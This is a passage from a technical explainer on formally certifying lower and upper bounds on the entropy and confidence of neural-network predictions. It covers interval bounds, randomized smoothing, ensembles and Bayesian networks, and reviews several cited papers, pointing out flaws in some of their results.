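The entropy therefore lies between 0.746 and 1.030 nats. A system that abstains above 0.5 nats will abstain on every input in the perturbation set, and one that abstains above 1.05 nats will answer on all of them. With a threshold of 0.9 nats, the certificate guarantees neither outcome.

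### Why the minimum is harder than it looks

When there are ten classes, a verifier can try every corner. It lets one class vary, sets each of the others to one of its two limits, and keeps the combinations that add up to 1. This gives at most 10 × 2⁹, or 5,120, candidates, but the number grows exponentially with the number of classes. *Information Fusion on Belief Networks* (2020) gives an example in which M classes each have limits of 0 and 2/M. Any half of the classes can share all the probability, so 100 classes give about 10²⁹ corners.

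*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states a much faster method. It bounds the entropy of attention weights, which set how much each word in a language model draws on the others. These weights also come from a softmax and add up to 1, so the problem is the same. The paper states that "greedily saturating bounds" finds the minimum entropy in a time that grows only slightly faster than the number of weights. A natural reading is that the method starts every class at its lower limit, then gives the remaining probability to the class with the highest upper limit, then to the next highest, and so on.

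That procedure can fail when the lower limits differ. Suppose one class's probability must lie between 0.10 and 0.50, and the probabilities of two other classes must each lie between 0.25 and 0.45. Greedy filling raises the first class to 0.50 and leaves the others at 0.25, which gives an entropy of 1.040 nats. But the prediction (0.10, 0.45, 0.45) also respects all the limits and has an entropy of 0.949 nats, so a certificate that entropy is at least 1.040 would be false.

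No other filling order is likely to fix this in general, because Xiang and colleagues prove that finding the minimum is NP-hard. The term −p ln p rises and then falls as p grows, so they can choose a lower and an upper limit for each class that give the term the same value. All predictions that put every class at one of its limits then have the same entropy, which is lower than that of any other prediction within the limits. Such a prediction can have the required total exactly when a certain list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether a list does so is a known NP-hard problem.

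One of two practical options is a fast exact method from Xiang and colleagues, which works when no class's range lies strictly inside another's. The verifier sorts the classes, sets the lower ones to their lower limits and the upper ones to their upper limits, and gives the remaining probability to one class in between. The six-corner example meets this condition, and the method finds its minimum entropy of 0.746.

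When ranges do nest, the verifier can replace every lower limit with zero and then fill greedily. This gives the largest possible top probability, the largest possible sum of the top two, and so on down the list, so no prediction within the relaxed limits can have lower entropy. Every prediction that meets the original limits also meets the relaxed ones, so the bound holds for the original problem too. In the example where the greedy method failed, this relaxation gives (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and a lower bound of 0.856 nats, which is below the true minimum of 0.949 nats.

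### Working directly from logits

A verifier can also skip the probabilities and search for the lowest entropy over the limits on the logits. To see where the minimum lies, start with the effect of one logit zᵢ on each probability. Raising it changes pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and every other pₖ at the rate −pᵢpₖ. Each pₖ in turn changes the entropy at the rate −(ln pₖ + 1). Multiplying the two rates for each class and adding up the products gives

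∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + 1) + pᵢ Σ pₖ(ln pₖ + 1)

where the sum runs over all classes. It equals 1 − H, which leaves the slope given earlier:

∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H)

Raising a logit thus increases the entropy while that class's probability is below exp(−H), and reduces it once the probability is above. If the other logits stay fixed, the entropy can only rise, only fall, or rise and then fall. It can't fall and then rise, because the other classes keep their proportions to one another. With H′ for the entropy of those proportions, the total entropy is

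H = −pᵢ ln pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ)H′

which is a concave function of pᵢ, and pᵢ always increases with zᵢ.

The lowest entropy along any one logit's range is therefore at one of its ends. Moving each logit in turn to whichever end gives less entropy never increases the entropy, and it finishes at a corner of the box of allowed logits, so the minimum over the box lies at a corner. The box has 2ᴷ corners for K classes, which is 1,024 for a digit classifier. One pass through the logits does not reliably find the best corner, so a certificate has to check them all or use a further bound.

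### Working from confidence alone

Many certificates limit only the confidence, but simple formulas turn them into limits on entropy. Entropy is the average of −ln pₖ, weighted by the probabilities themselves. If no probability exceeds m, no term in the average is below −ln m, and so

H ≥ −ln m

The certified limit of 22.7% for the chimpanzee thus proves an entropy of at least 1.48 nats. The entropy can't be quite that low, because probabilities of 0.227 don't add up to exactly 1. The least uncertain prediction within this limit has four classes at 0.227 and one at 0.092, which raises the bound to 1.57 nats.

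For the opposite direction, suppose the confidence is at least m, where m is no lower than 1/K. Entropy is highest when the leading class has exactly m and the other classes share the rest equally:

H ≤ h(m) + (1 − m) ln(K − 1)

where h(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes. A confidence of at least 0.9 keeps the entropy below 0.55 nats with ten classes, but only below 1.02 with a thousand, since the last tenth of the probability can then spread over 999 classes.

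Each conversion loses information. Over ten classes, a certificate that confidence is at most 0.227 implies an entropy of at least 1.57 nats, but converting that entropy bound back proves only that confidence is below about 0.60. If confidence is the quantity of interest, it is better to keep the confidence certificate in its original form.

The toy network shows how much the choice of route matters. Its entropy at the original input is 1.025 nats, out of a maximum of 1.099 for three classes.

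| What the verifier uses | Certified minimum entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Confidence of at most 0.557, with −ln m | 0.585 |
| Confidence of at most 0.557, with the tight formula | 0.687 |
| Separate IBP limits on the three logits | 0.800 |
| Limits on every probability, from logit differences | 0.949 |
| True minimum over the perturbation set | 0.989 |

The first four bounds are all true. The network's entropy never falls below 0.989 nats, but a system with a threshold of 0.9 nats could use only the fourth bound.

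Even the fourth bound has some slack. IBP allows z₁ − z₃ to reach 1.4, but the real maximum is 1.2. The minimizing corner combines the largest p₁ with the smallest p₃, but no input produces both. Larger networks lose precision in the same places, and the softmax can make this much worse. In their analysis of attention, Zhang and colleagues identify the softmax as the dominant source of imprecision, because an error in a logit passes through an exponential.

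### Keeping logits and probabilities together

Constant limits on the probabilities discard their connection to the logits. Wei and colleagues preserve part of this connection with limits that change with the logits. Their lower limits are convex functions of the logits, which curve upwards, and their upper limits are concave. The region between them is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Standard optimization methods can therefore search the region without getting stuck at a point that is best only among those nearby.

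Earlier work on language-model verification used straight lines to bound the softmax. Wei and colleagues first replace some of those lines with the curves they approximate, then derive tighter bounds from the logarithm of the softmax. Their formulas can be compared in an example with two classes and a logit gap between −2 and 2, at the point where the gap is zero and both classes have a probability of 0.5.

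| Type of limit | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential and reciprocal curves | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Logarithm of the softmax | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The logarithmic upper limit is provably at least as tight as the other two for any number of classes. The logarithmic lower limit has that guarantee only for two classes, though exceptions were uncommon in numerical tests with more than two classes.

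These limits on the softmax help more with upper bounds on entropy than with lower bounds. Entropy is concave, and maximizing a concave function over a convex region is tractable. Minimizing it still requires considering the region's corners, and tighter limits don't remove that difficulty.

### Checking confidence with standard verifiers

Most neural-network verifiers accept only simple linear conditions on the logits, such as "the logit for 4 stays above the logit for 9". *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) offers a small formal language for richer conditions. It has two basic kinds of statement, a linear inequality between logits and a comparison of one class's confidence with a fixed number, which users can join with "and" and "or".

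One such condition, relaxed robustness, allows a wrong label as long as its confidence stays below a threshold. Another, strong robustness, requires the right label with high confidence. Afzal and colleagues illustrate strong robustness with a picture of a ship, where changes of at most 16/255 per pixel did not change the label but cut its confidence from 96% to 22%.

To make confidence linear, they compare a class only with its strongest rival. With K classes and b as a fraction between 0 and 1, confidence in a class is

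- below b if its lead over the strongest rival is less than ln(b / (1 − b));
- above b if its lead is more than ln((K − 1)b / (1 − b)).

With ten classes and b = 0.9, these leads are 2.20 and 4.39. A lead between these values satisfies neither test, so the approximation can raise false alarms. For example, a prediction that fails the test for "below 0.9" may have a confidence of only 0.5.

The leading class always has a lead of at least zero, so the rule for "below b" can never prove a confidence limit of 0.5 or less. The rule therefore can't certify a lower entropy bound of ln 2 (0.693 nats) or more through confidence alone. It also can't prove the chimpanzee's limit of 22.7%, because that requires counting all nine rival classes.

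The grammar accepts linear conditions directly, so a user could instead require that no two of the ten logits differ by more than 0.97. If a verifier proves this, the confidence is below 22.7% and the entropy is at least 2.19 nats, well above the 1.57 nats that follow from the confidence alone. This bound holds because all the logits lie in an interval 0.97 wide, so the entropy is lowest when some are at the top of the interval and the rest are at the bottom. Checking each possible number of logits at the top shows that the worst case has three. However, the condition is stricter than the confidence limit, so fewer inputs will satisfy it.

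Afzal and colleagues then build the whole condition into the network. To check that none of several linear expressions is positive, they pass each through a ReLU and add the results. The sum is zero if the check succeeds and positive otherwise. Conditions that mix "and" and "or" need an extra step because a positive number has opposite meanings for the two. This step subtracts the signal from a constant to reverse its direction before the next layer. The enlarged network has a single output, so the verifier only has to compare it with one number.

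The evaluation covered 8,870 benchmarks, each pairing a network with a property to check. The networks classified digits, small photographs, traffic signs or ImageNet pictures, and the largest had 138 million parameters. On digits, the added layers let αβ-CROWN, the winner of the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2024, outperform Marabou, a solver that can take the conditions directly. Marabou also did better with the added layers than with the conditions written as constraints. It ran out of memory on many of the larger networks, so the comparison covers only digits. On the harder datasets, αβ-CROWN timed out on a fairly small share of the benchmarks. These results show that checking confidence conditions is practical at that scale, but not that most inputs satisfy them, since a benchmark also counts as solved when the verifier finds a counterexample.

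### Entropy inside a language model

Zhang and colleagues have bounded the entropy of attention weights in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. This entropy is low when the weights are concentrated on a few words and high when they are spread evenly over many. A certified bound shows whether the weights stay concentrated or spread out when the input changes slightly.

Attention multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, but interval arithmetic treats them as if they varied independently. Zhang and colleagues instead represent the allowed inputs and the resulting scores as polynomials in the input changes, which can keep the products exact. They also require the attention weights to add up to 1. The table gives the width of the entropy range when each number representing a word can change by up to 0.001.

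| Layer of GPT-2 | Attack search (nats) | Zhang and colleagues (nats) | IBP (nats) | CROWN (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.387 | 0.505 |
| Second | 0.030 | 0.398 | 0.773 | 1.458 |

CROWN gives looser bounds than IBP here, although linear relaxation is usually tighter. CROWN relaxes each small product separately, while the version of IBP in this comparison adds the products first, so some of them can cancel.

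In the first row, the certified range is narrower than the range an attack found, but a valid certificate's range must be at least as wide. A similar problem appears in a test of whether a head, one of the parallel attention units in a layer, keeps enough weight on chosen words. The method certified 95.4% of cases, but the property survived attack in only 89.0%, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks broke it in certified cases. Either the certificates or the attack measurements must contain an error. Greedy filling could make the entropy range too narrow, but it would not explain the second discrepancy.

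The second layer's limits have a different weakness, because they depend on an estimate of how much the first layer departs from a straight-line approximation. Zhang and colleagues make this estimate from 30 sampled points and add a safety margin. When they multiplied a similar estimate by 1.5 to certify GPT-2's final output, attacks broke two of the certified cases. They found no more failures after raising the factor to 2, although this does not prove that none exist. A fully proved limit is available as a fallback, but on a small test network it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one, so certificates based on it would be far looser.

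Running time also rises steeply with model size. For GPT-2's second layer, Zhang and colleagues report about 22 seconds per input in their main results and about 220 in an appendix. For the same layer of a version with 355 million parameters, they report about 2,700 seconds (45 minutes). The allowed changes are also small. They estimate that a maximum change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of what it would take to turn one word into its nearest neighbour, so even a sound certificate of this size would not cover replacing a single word.

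## What can be certified when the prediction is an average over noise or over many networks?

A verifier that computes bounds layer by layer gets looser bounds as the network gets deeper. Averaging over noise avoids this problem. If a system adds random noise to an input many times and averages the network's outputs, the average can change only slowly as the input changes, whatever the network's structure. The certificate depends on the noise and does not require access to the weights.

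Other systems average over networks. An ensemble combines several trained networks, and a Bayesian neural network averages over a distribution of weights. These averages are not guaranteed to be stable, and Arce and colleagues' entropy attacks succeeded against one of them. To certify such an average, a verifier has to bound the networks themselves.

### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing works on any score between 0 and 1, such as a class probability or a vote that equals 1 when the network picks a certain class and 0 otherwise. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, the method certifies the average of any bounded function, so the score can also be entropy divided by its maximum, ln K. The procedure has four steps.

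1. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and run the network on the noisy copy. Repeat this n times.
2. Average the n scores.
3. Put a confidence limit on the average, since a finite sample only estimates the true mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for bounded scores, puts the true mean at or above the sample average minus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − α. For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this subtracts 0.0059.
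4. Apply the Gaussian shift bound. If the true mean is at least q, then moving the input by an ℓ₂ distance of r leaves it at or above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Replacing the minus sign with a plus, and q with an upper limit on the mean, gives an upper bound.

The formula comes from a worst case. The noisy copies form a cloud that moves with the input. Among all scores with mean q, the mean can fall fastest for a score that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, with the boundary at right angles to the movement. The centre of the cloud starts Φ⁻¹(q) standard deviations inside the boundary, and a move of r brings it r/σ standard deviations closer. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any bounded score, extending a 2019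 theorem by Cohen and colleagues about votes. According to *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), such worst-case arguments have performed better than earlier derivations based on differential privacy.

Suppose 100,000 noisy copies of an unfamiliar image have an average entropy of 80.6% of the maximum. After allowing for sampling error, the true mean is at least 80%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84, the mean entropy after a shift with r/σ = 0.5 is at least Φ(0.84 − 0.5) = Φ(0.34), or about 63% of the maximum.

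| Shift r/σ | Certified minimum, as a share of maximum entropy | With ten classes (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.84 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 1.46 |
| 1 | 44% | 1.01 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.28 |

With σ = 0.25, the 63% row covers changes of up to 0.125 in ℓ₂ distance. A change of 0.125 spread evenly over a 28-by-28 image shifts each pixel by a little more than one brightness step. More noise would cover larger changes, but the network would have to classify noisier images. Heavy noise could also raise the mean entropy of ordinary digits until it no longer separated them from unfamiliar images.

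The certificate applies to the mean entropy over the noise, so it doesn't protect a system that uses only the entropy of the clean image. A system that uses the mean must estimate it for each input. With 1,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000, the allowance for sampling error grows to 5.9 percentage points. The estimate for an altered image whose true mean is 63% could then fall below a threshold of 60%, even though the certificate is correct. The engineer therefore needs a gap between the certified bound and the threshold, or more samples at run time.

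### Entropy of the average or average of the entropies?

There are two ways to measure the entropy of a smoothed classifier. One is to average the class probabilities over the noisy copies and take the entropy of the result. The other is to take the entropy of each noisy prediction and average those, which gives the mean entropy used above. Write p for the prediction on one noisy copy and p̄ for the averaged prediction. The difference between the two measures is

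H(p̄) − mean of H(p) = mean of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / p̄ₖ)

where the sum runs over the classes. Because ln t is never more than t − 1, each logarithm is at least 1 − p̄ₖ/pₖ. Multiplying by pₖ and summing gives Σ pₖ − Σ p̄ₖ, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The entropy of the averaged prediction is therefore never smaller than the mean entropy, as the concavity of entropy implies. The gap measures how much the noisy copies disagree.

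The entropy of the averaged prediction can be much larger than the mean entropy. Suppose a classifier assigns probability 0.991 to "4" on half the noisy copies and 0.991 to "9" on the other half, with 0.001 on every other class. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.07 nats, so the mean entropy is also 0.07. The averaged prediction has 0.496 on each of the two digits and an entropy of 0.75. A system that abstains above 0.5 nats would answer if it used the mean entropy and abstain if it used the entropy of the averaged prediction.

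A lower bound on mean entropy guarantees that the individual noisy predictions stay uncertain on average, and it is also a lower bound on the entropy of the averaged prediction. The converse fails because the averaged prediction can be uncertain even when every noisy prediction is confident.

The relation is reversed for upper bounds. An upper bound on the entropy of the averaged prediction also limits the mean entropy from above, but the averaged prediction can be nearly uniform even when the mean entropy is small. This happens if the noisy copies of an image fall into ten equal groups and the classifier predicts a different digit for each group with near certainty.

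A verifier can bound the entropy of the averaged prediction directly by applying the shift bound to each class's mean probability and then finding the lowest and highest entropy within the resulting bounds. With ten classes this requires 20 confidence limits, but keeping the total chance of error at 0.001 raises the sampling allowance only from 0.0059 to 0.0070. The next table compares this method with the one based on mean entropy, at r/σ = 0.5 and leaving out sampling error.

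| Predictions on the noisy copies | Entropy of the averaged prediction (nats) | Certified minimum from mean entropy (nats) | Certified minimum from class probabilities (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy: 0.3 on one class, 0.7 spread evenly over nine | 2.15 | 1.94 | 1.62 |
| Half the copies: 0.991 on "4"; the other half: 0.991 on "9" | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

The bound from mean entropy is better when each copy's prediction is uncertain, and the bound from class probabilities is better when the uncertainty comes from differences between the copies' predictions. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the larger, provided it splits the permitted chance of error between them.

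All of this assumes that the system takes an ordinary average of the probabilities. *CEAR* (2026) compares ways of combining the members of a smoothed ensemble and finds that geometric averaging certifies the most handwritten digits at small radii, though the advantage fades at larger ones. Geometric averaging multiplies the members' probabilities, takes a root and rescales the results to add up to 1. The inequality can then fail. With two classes, members with confidences of 0.88 and 0.99995 in the same class have a mean entropy of 0.18 nats, but their geometric average has an entropy of only 0.02, so a lower bound on the members' mean entropy is not a lower bound on the ensemble's entropy.

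### Using the whole distribution of scores

Standard smoothing certificates count each noisy copy of the input as one vote for a class, whether the network's confidence is 51% or 99%. If 95% of the copies are assigned the same class and σ is 0.25, the label is certified within a distance of about 0.41, even if the network is barely more than 50% confident on every copy. Kumar and colleagues plotted certified radius against prediction score for networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet, and found very little correlation. Many ImageNet images had a large radius and a low score.

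They therefore certified the average confidence itself. The shift bound already does this, but it uses only the mean, so it must allow for a score that is 1 for some noisy copies and 0 for the rest. Suppose the score is 0.55 on every copy, wherever the input moves. The average confidence then never changes, but with σ = 0.25 the shift bound guarantees only that it stays above 0.5 within a distance of about 0.03.

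Kumar and colleagues recover the lost information by splitting the score into levels s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ. For each level, they estimate the probability that a noisy copy scores at least that much, and take a lower limit pⱼ on it. Whether a copy reaches a level is a yes-or-no question, so the shift bound applies to each probability separately. Adding up the levels gives

mean score after the shift ≥ Σ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − r/σ)

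with s₀ = 0. The confidence limits come from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers all the levels at once. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the allowance is 0.0062.

In the example with a constant score of 0.55, the certified distance rises from about 0.03 to 0.29. It stays finite because a finite sample can't rule out that 0.62% of the noisy copies score zero.

The same calculation improves the entropy certificate. If every sampled copy has an entropy of 80% of the maximum, the certified minimum at r/σ = 0.5 rises from 63% to 78%. The improvement is small when the copies are split between very high and very low entropy, because their distribution resembles the worst case.

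In tests with 100,000 copies per image, the method certified noticeably more CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images than the plain shift bound did. Kumar and colleagues report experiments only with lower bounds on confidence, which rule out false doubt. Their theorem also gives upper bounds, which would rule out false confidence.

### Letting noisy copies vote "uncertain"

Däubener and colleagues return to votes but add an "uncertain" option. Each noisy copy counts as a vote for a class if the network's entropy on it is below a threshold, and as a vote for "uncertain" otherwise. The smoothed classifier outputs the option with the most votes. The certificate concerns the share of noisy copies with high entropy, so it does not bound the mean entropy or the entropy of the averaged prediction.

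Write p_same for the share of votes for the predicted class, p_unc for the share of "uncertain" votes, and p_wrong for the share of the strongest other class. The radius within which the classifier keeps its label and stays confident is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_same) − Φ⁻¹(the larger of p_unc and p_wrong))

The factor of one half is there because the leader can lose votes while its rival gains them, so each has to cover only half the gap. The radius within which the classifier is supposed to keep its label or become uncertain is

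(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_same + p_unc) − Φ⁻¹(p_wrong))

Däubener and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies to identify the leading options and, for most of their networks, another 100,000 to estimate the shares. They chose the entropy threshold so that abstaining reduced accuracy on separate images by at most one percentage point. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, which is the percentage of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius exceeds the stated distance. SmoothAdv is a network trained on attacked noisy images. SmoothCCAT removes the noise before classifying and uses a network trained to give less confident predictions as an image moves towards an adversarial one.

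| Network and ℓ₂ distance | Same label and confident (%) | Same label, ignoring uncertainty (%) | Same label or uncertain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, 0.4 | 58.89 | 60.22 | 60.89 |
| SmoothAdv, 0.8 | 37.89 | 38.22 | 38.22 |
| SmoothCCAT, 0.4 | 44.11 | 47.78 | 48.78 |
| SmoothCCAT, 0.8 | 14.00 | 23.67 | 24.44 |

For SmoothAdv the differences are small. Of the 900 test images, 12 fewer were certified at a distance of 0.4 when confidence was required, and six more when uncertainty was allowed. The confident radius equalled the plain radius for two thirds of the correctly labelled images, because almost no noisy copies were uncertain. It was larger for about 2%, which can happen when "uncertain" takes more votes from the runner-up than from the leader.

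The requirement to stay confident affects SmoothCCAT much more, as one would expect from its training. At a distance of 0.8, it removes two fifths of the model's certified images.

Däubener and colleagues found that the gap between the two highest class probabilities enlarged the "same label or uncertain" radius more than entropy did when used as the uncertainty score. For a version of SmoothCCAT with slightly more noise, this radius was on average 20.9% larger than the plain label radius using the gap, and 13.7% larger using entropy.

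### A gap in the proof of the larger radius

The proof for "same label or uncertain" treats those two options as a single class. It correctly shows that, inside the radius, their combined votes exceed the votes for any wrong label. But the classifier counts them separately when it chooses its output. If 26% of the noisy copies vote for the original label, 25% vote "uncertain" and 49% vote for a wrong label, the two options have 51% of the votes combined, but the classifier outputs the wrong label.

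This can happen inside the stated radius. Suppose the shares at the original input are 0.40 for the predicted label, 0.25 for "uncertain" and 0.35 for one wrong label. The formula gives a radius of 0.385σ. Suppose also that the three regions are parallel bands, with "uncertain" between the two labels. Moving the input 0.3σ towards the wrong label's band changes the shares to 0.29, 0.24 and 0.47. The wrong label now has the largest share, so the classifier predicts it confidently, although the certificate rules this out within 0.385σ.

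The radius does hold if the classifier outputs a label only when it has more than half of all the votes, and abstains otherwise. A wrong label with fewer votes than the other two options combined can't have a majority. The radius also holds under a slightly looser rule, where a label must have more votes than any single rival label and "uncertain" combined.

Under the original rule, a valid radius for excluding a confident wrong label is

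(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_same) − Φ⁻¹(p_wrong))

because a wrong label can't win while the original label still has more votes. In the example this is only 0.066σ. The 58.89% in the table is unaffected, since it rests on the smaller radius. The 60.89% needs one of the stricter voting rules, and the percentage would have to be recalculated because those rules make the classifier abstain more often on unaltered images too.

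### Averaging over the weights of a Bayesian network

The shift bound works because moving the input also moves the distribution of noisy inputs. In a Bayesian neural network, the randomness is in the weights, and moving the input doesn't change their distribution. The average prediction can therefore change as abruptly as the predictions of the individual networks.

To bound this average, Wicker, Patane and colleagues draw sample weights from the network's distribution and put a box around each sample, giving every weight a lower and an upper limit (*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2023 preprint, later revised). If the weights have independent Gaussian distributions, the exact probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight. Interval bound propagation then bounds the class probabilities over all allowed inputs and all weights in the box. The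 only change from the ordinary method is that the weights vary as well as the unit values, so the verifier checks all four combinations of their limits when it multiplies a weight by a unit's value.

For boxes J₁, J₂ and so on that don't overlap, the averaged probability of class k satisfies

p̄ₖ ≤ Σ P(Jᵢ) × (upper limit on pₖ in Jᵢ) + (1 − Σ P(Jᵢ))

The last term covers the worst case, in which all the weights outside the boxes give class k a probability of 1. If the boxes hold 90% of the probability over weights and each limits the probability of class k to 0.3, the bound is 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37. If they hold 80%, the bound rises to 0.44.

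The preprint applies this to a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units, tested on 1,000 pictures of clothing. It calls a prediction uncertain if no class has an averaged probability above 0.4. With ten classes, such a prediction has an entropy of at least 1.05 nats. The reported bounds guarantee uncertainty, on average over the pictures, for changes of up to 0.06 per pixel, but guarantee nothing at 0.10. Each picture took about 25 seconds on one processor core.

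The settings reported for this experiment don't fit the method as described. They are five boxes, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of its sample. Such a box contains at most 98.8% of the probability for a single weight, and therefore less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the probability for all of the network's roughly 100,000 weights together. Five of these boxes would leave almost all the probability outside, and the upper bound would be 1. To contain 90% of the probability, a single box would have to extend about 4.9 standard deviations either side, which would make the interval bounds inside it looser. The experiment may have used wider boxes or a different calculation, but the certified figures are hard to rely on without knowing which.

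In a test on traffic signs, training for robustness made certification possible but lowered accuracy. The preprint reports that a convolutional network trained this way to distinguish two kinds of sign was certified as uncertain on 398 of 400 images of random noise, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. "Uncertain" meant a confidence below 0.55, when the lowest possible confidence with two classes is 0.5. The network was only 72% accurate. With ordinary training it was 98% accurate, but the method could not certify any of the images.

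In the revised version, Wicker and colleagues report a network that classifies three kinds of traffic sign with 96% accuracy and has useful certificates for changes of around 0.001. They also trained a four-layer network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and counted an image as uncertain if neither class had a probability above 0.8, equivalent to an entropy of at least 0.50 nats. They certified uncertainty for some 28-by-28 pictures of digits and clothing, but could not certify it at 224 by 224 for any useful range of changes.

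The coverage problem does not arise for an ensemble, or for any Bayesian method that represents the distribution by a finite list of networks, because the list covers the whole distribution and each network's share of the average is known. A verifier can compute a lower bound on each network's entropy and average the bounds, weighted by those shares. Because entropy is concave, the result is also a lower bound on the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction. It will usually be loose, because different networks reach their lowest entropy at different inputs.

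### Bounding an average without dividing up the weights

Berrada and colleagues found a way to bound the average without boxes. Let h be the random output of a hidden layer and c(h) the score that the rest of the network computes from it. For any function λ,

mean of c(h) = mean of (c(h) − λ(h)) + mean of λ(h)

If we replace the first mean with the largest value of c(h) − λ(h), and the second with its largest value over the allowed inputs, the total can only stay the same or increase. This gives an upper bound for every choice of λ, so an optimization program can adjust λ to minimize the bound and still have a valid one whenever it stops. If λ equals c, the bound is exact but as hard to compute as the original problem. If λ is linear, the second mean is easy to compute because it depends only on the average weights.

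A single unit with dropout illustrates the gain. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, and the unit's output h is 2x half the time and 0 otherwise. The score is 1/(1 + exp(−h)), the probability of one of two classes. The largest possible average score is 0.690, at x = 1. A verifier that assumes the worst output gives an upper bound of 0.881, and the best linear λ gives 0.731.

In a deeper network, each layer has its own function, and the bound splits into one small problem per layer. The last problem involves the softmax, and Berrada and colleagues solve it exactly by trying every combination of logits at their lower limit, at their upper limit or in between. For ten classes, there are 59,049 combinations.

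They tested the method on networks that had not been specially trained to be certifiable, using upper bounds on the averaged class probabilities to flag unfamiliar images. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for this task. The guaranteed values are lower bounds on the AUC that hold against every allowed change. The last column gives the AUC under an actual attack.

| Network and largest change per pixel | Guaranteed, interval-style bounds (%) | Guaranteed, Berrada and colleagues (%) | Under attack (%) |
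|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, two hidden layers of 128 units, 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 |
| The same, 0.05 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 88.8 |
| LeNet with dropout, 0.01 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 71.6 |
| VGG-64 with dropout, 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 |

The first two rows and the LeNet row use handwritten digits and letters. VGG-64, the largest network, classified small photographs, and the paper lists it as having 11.8 million neurons. The interval-style bounds took 372 seconds on VGG-64, and the method added about 49 seconds.

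An AUC of 50% is chance, so a guarantee of 29.5% is much better than zero but doesn't prove that the detector is useful under attack. Only the small Bayesian network has guarantees above chance, at changes of 0.01 and 0.03. The AUCs measured under attack are probably too optimistic, because they rise slightly between the first two rows even though allowing larger changes can't make the worst attack weaker.

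The method also requires each random weight to have a limited range. Berrada and colleagues cut off the Gaussian distributions at three standard deviations, so their certificates apply to that altered network. In a network with 100,000 weights, an ordinary Gaussian draw would put about 270 of them beyond the cut-off, so the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the network with full Gaussian weights.

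Berrada and colleagues include expected entropy among the properties their framework can express. Their example requires the mean entropy to be at least as high under strong input noise as under weak noise. They state this condition in an appendix and don't test it. Bounding entropy would need a new routine for the last layer, because the existing one handles only weighted sums of class probabilities. Their certified limits on averaged confidence imply a lower bound on the entropy of the averaged prediction, but these limits don't bound the mean entropy.

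Later work has tightened related certificates or extended them to other models. *BNN-DP* (2023) treats a Bayesian neural network as a random process that moves from layer to layer, and bounds one layer at a time. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that this gives more precise bounds than their boxes, but it covers only the averaged prediction, not the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) trains variational autoencoders, which use randomness to compress and reconstruct their inputs, to be easier to certify. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies the noise-averaged value of a network with a single numerical output. It is the most direct of the three to adapt to mean entropy, because a classifier followed by the entropy formula also has a single numerical output.

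## Can a certificate keep unfamiliar inputs marked as uncertain?

A lower bound on entropy can keep an unfamiliar input marked as uncertain only if the network is already uncertain about it, and ordinary networks often aren't. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that nearly every ReLU network assigns almost all probability to one class once the input is far enough from the training data. Later work changed the networks so that their uncertainty could be proved, at first only for inputs far from the data and then for images much closer to it.

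### Why confidence grows with distance

Each ReLU in the network either passes on its input or outputs zero. The points where ReLUs switch between the two divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Some of these regions must extend to infinity.

If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, the point αx eventually enters one of the unbounded regions and stays there. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

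zₖ − zⱼ = α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

where vₖ holds the weights for class k in that region and aₖ is its constant. Unless two classes have exactly the same weights there, the gap grows in proportion to α for almost every x. The probability of the leading class therefore approaches 1, and the entropy approaches zero.

The toy network used earlier to illustrate interval bounds behaves this way. At the input (0.5, 0.4), its entropy is 1.025 nats. Multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the logits by 10, which lowers the entropy to 0.37 nats. Multiplying the original input by 50 lowers the entropy to about 0.0005 nats.

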